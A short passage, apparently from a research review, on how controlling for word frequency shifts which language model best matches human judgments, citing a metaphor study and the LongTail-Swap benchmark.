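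Holding frequency constant can also change which model seems most like people. In Momen and Zarrieß's metaphor study, the barely trained model matched people's ratings best before this adjustment but came second to its fully trained version afterwards. Rare words affect rankings most when models score almost the same on common ones, as in LongTail-Swap, where the gap between model designs was usually wider on rare words.
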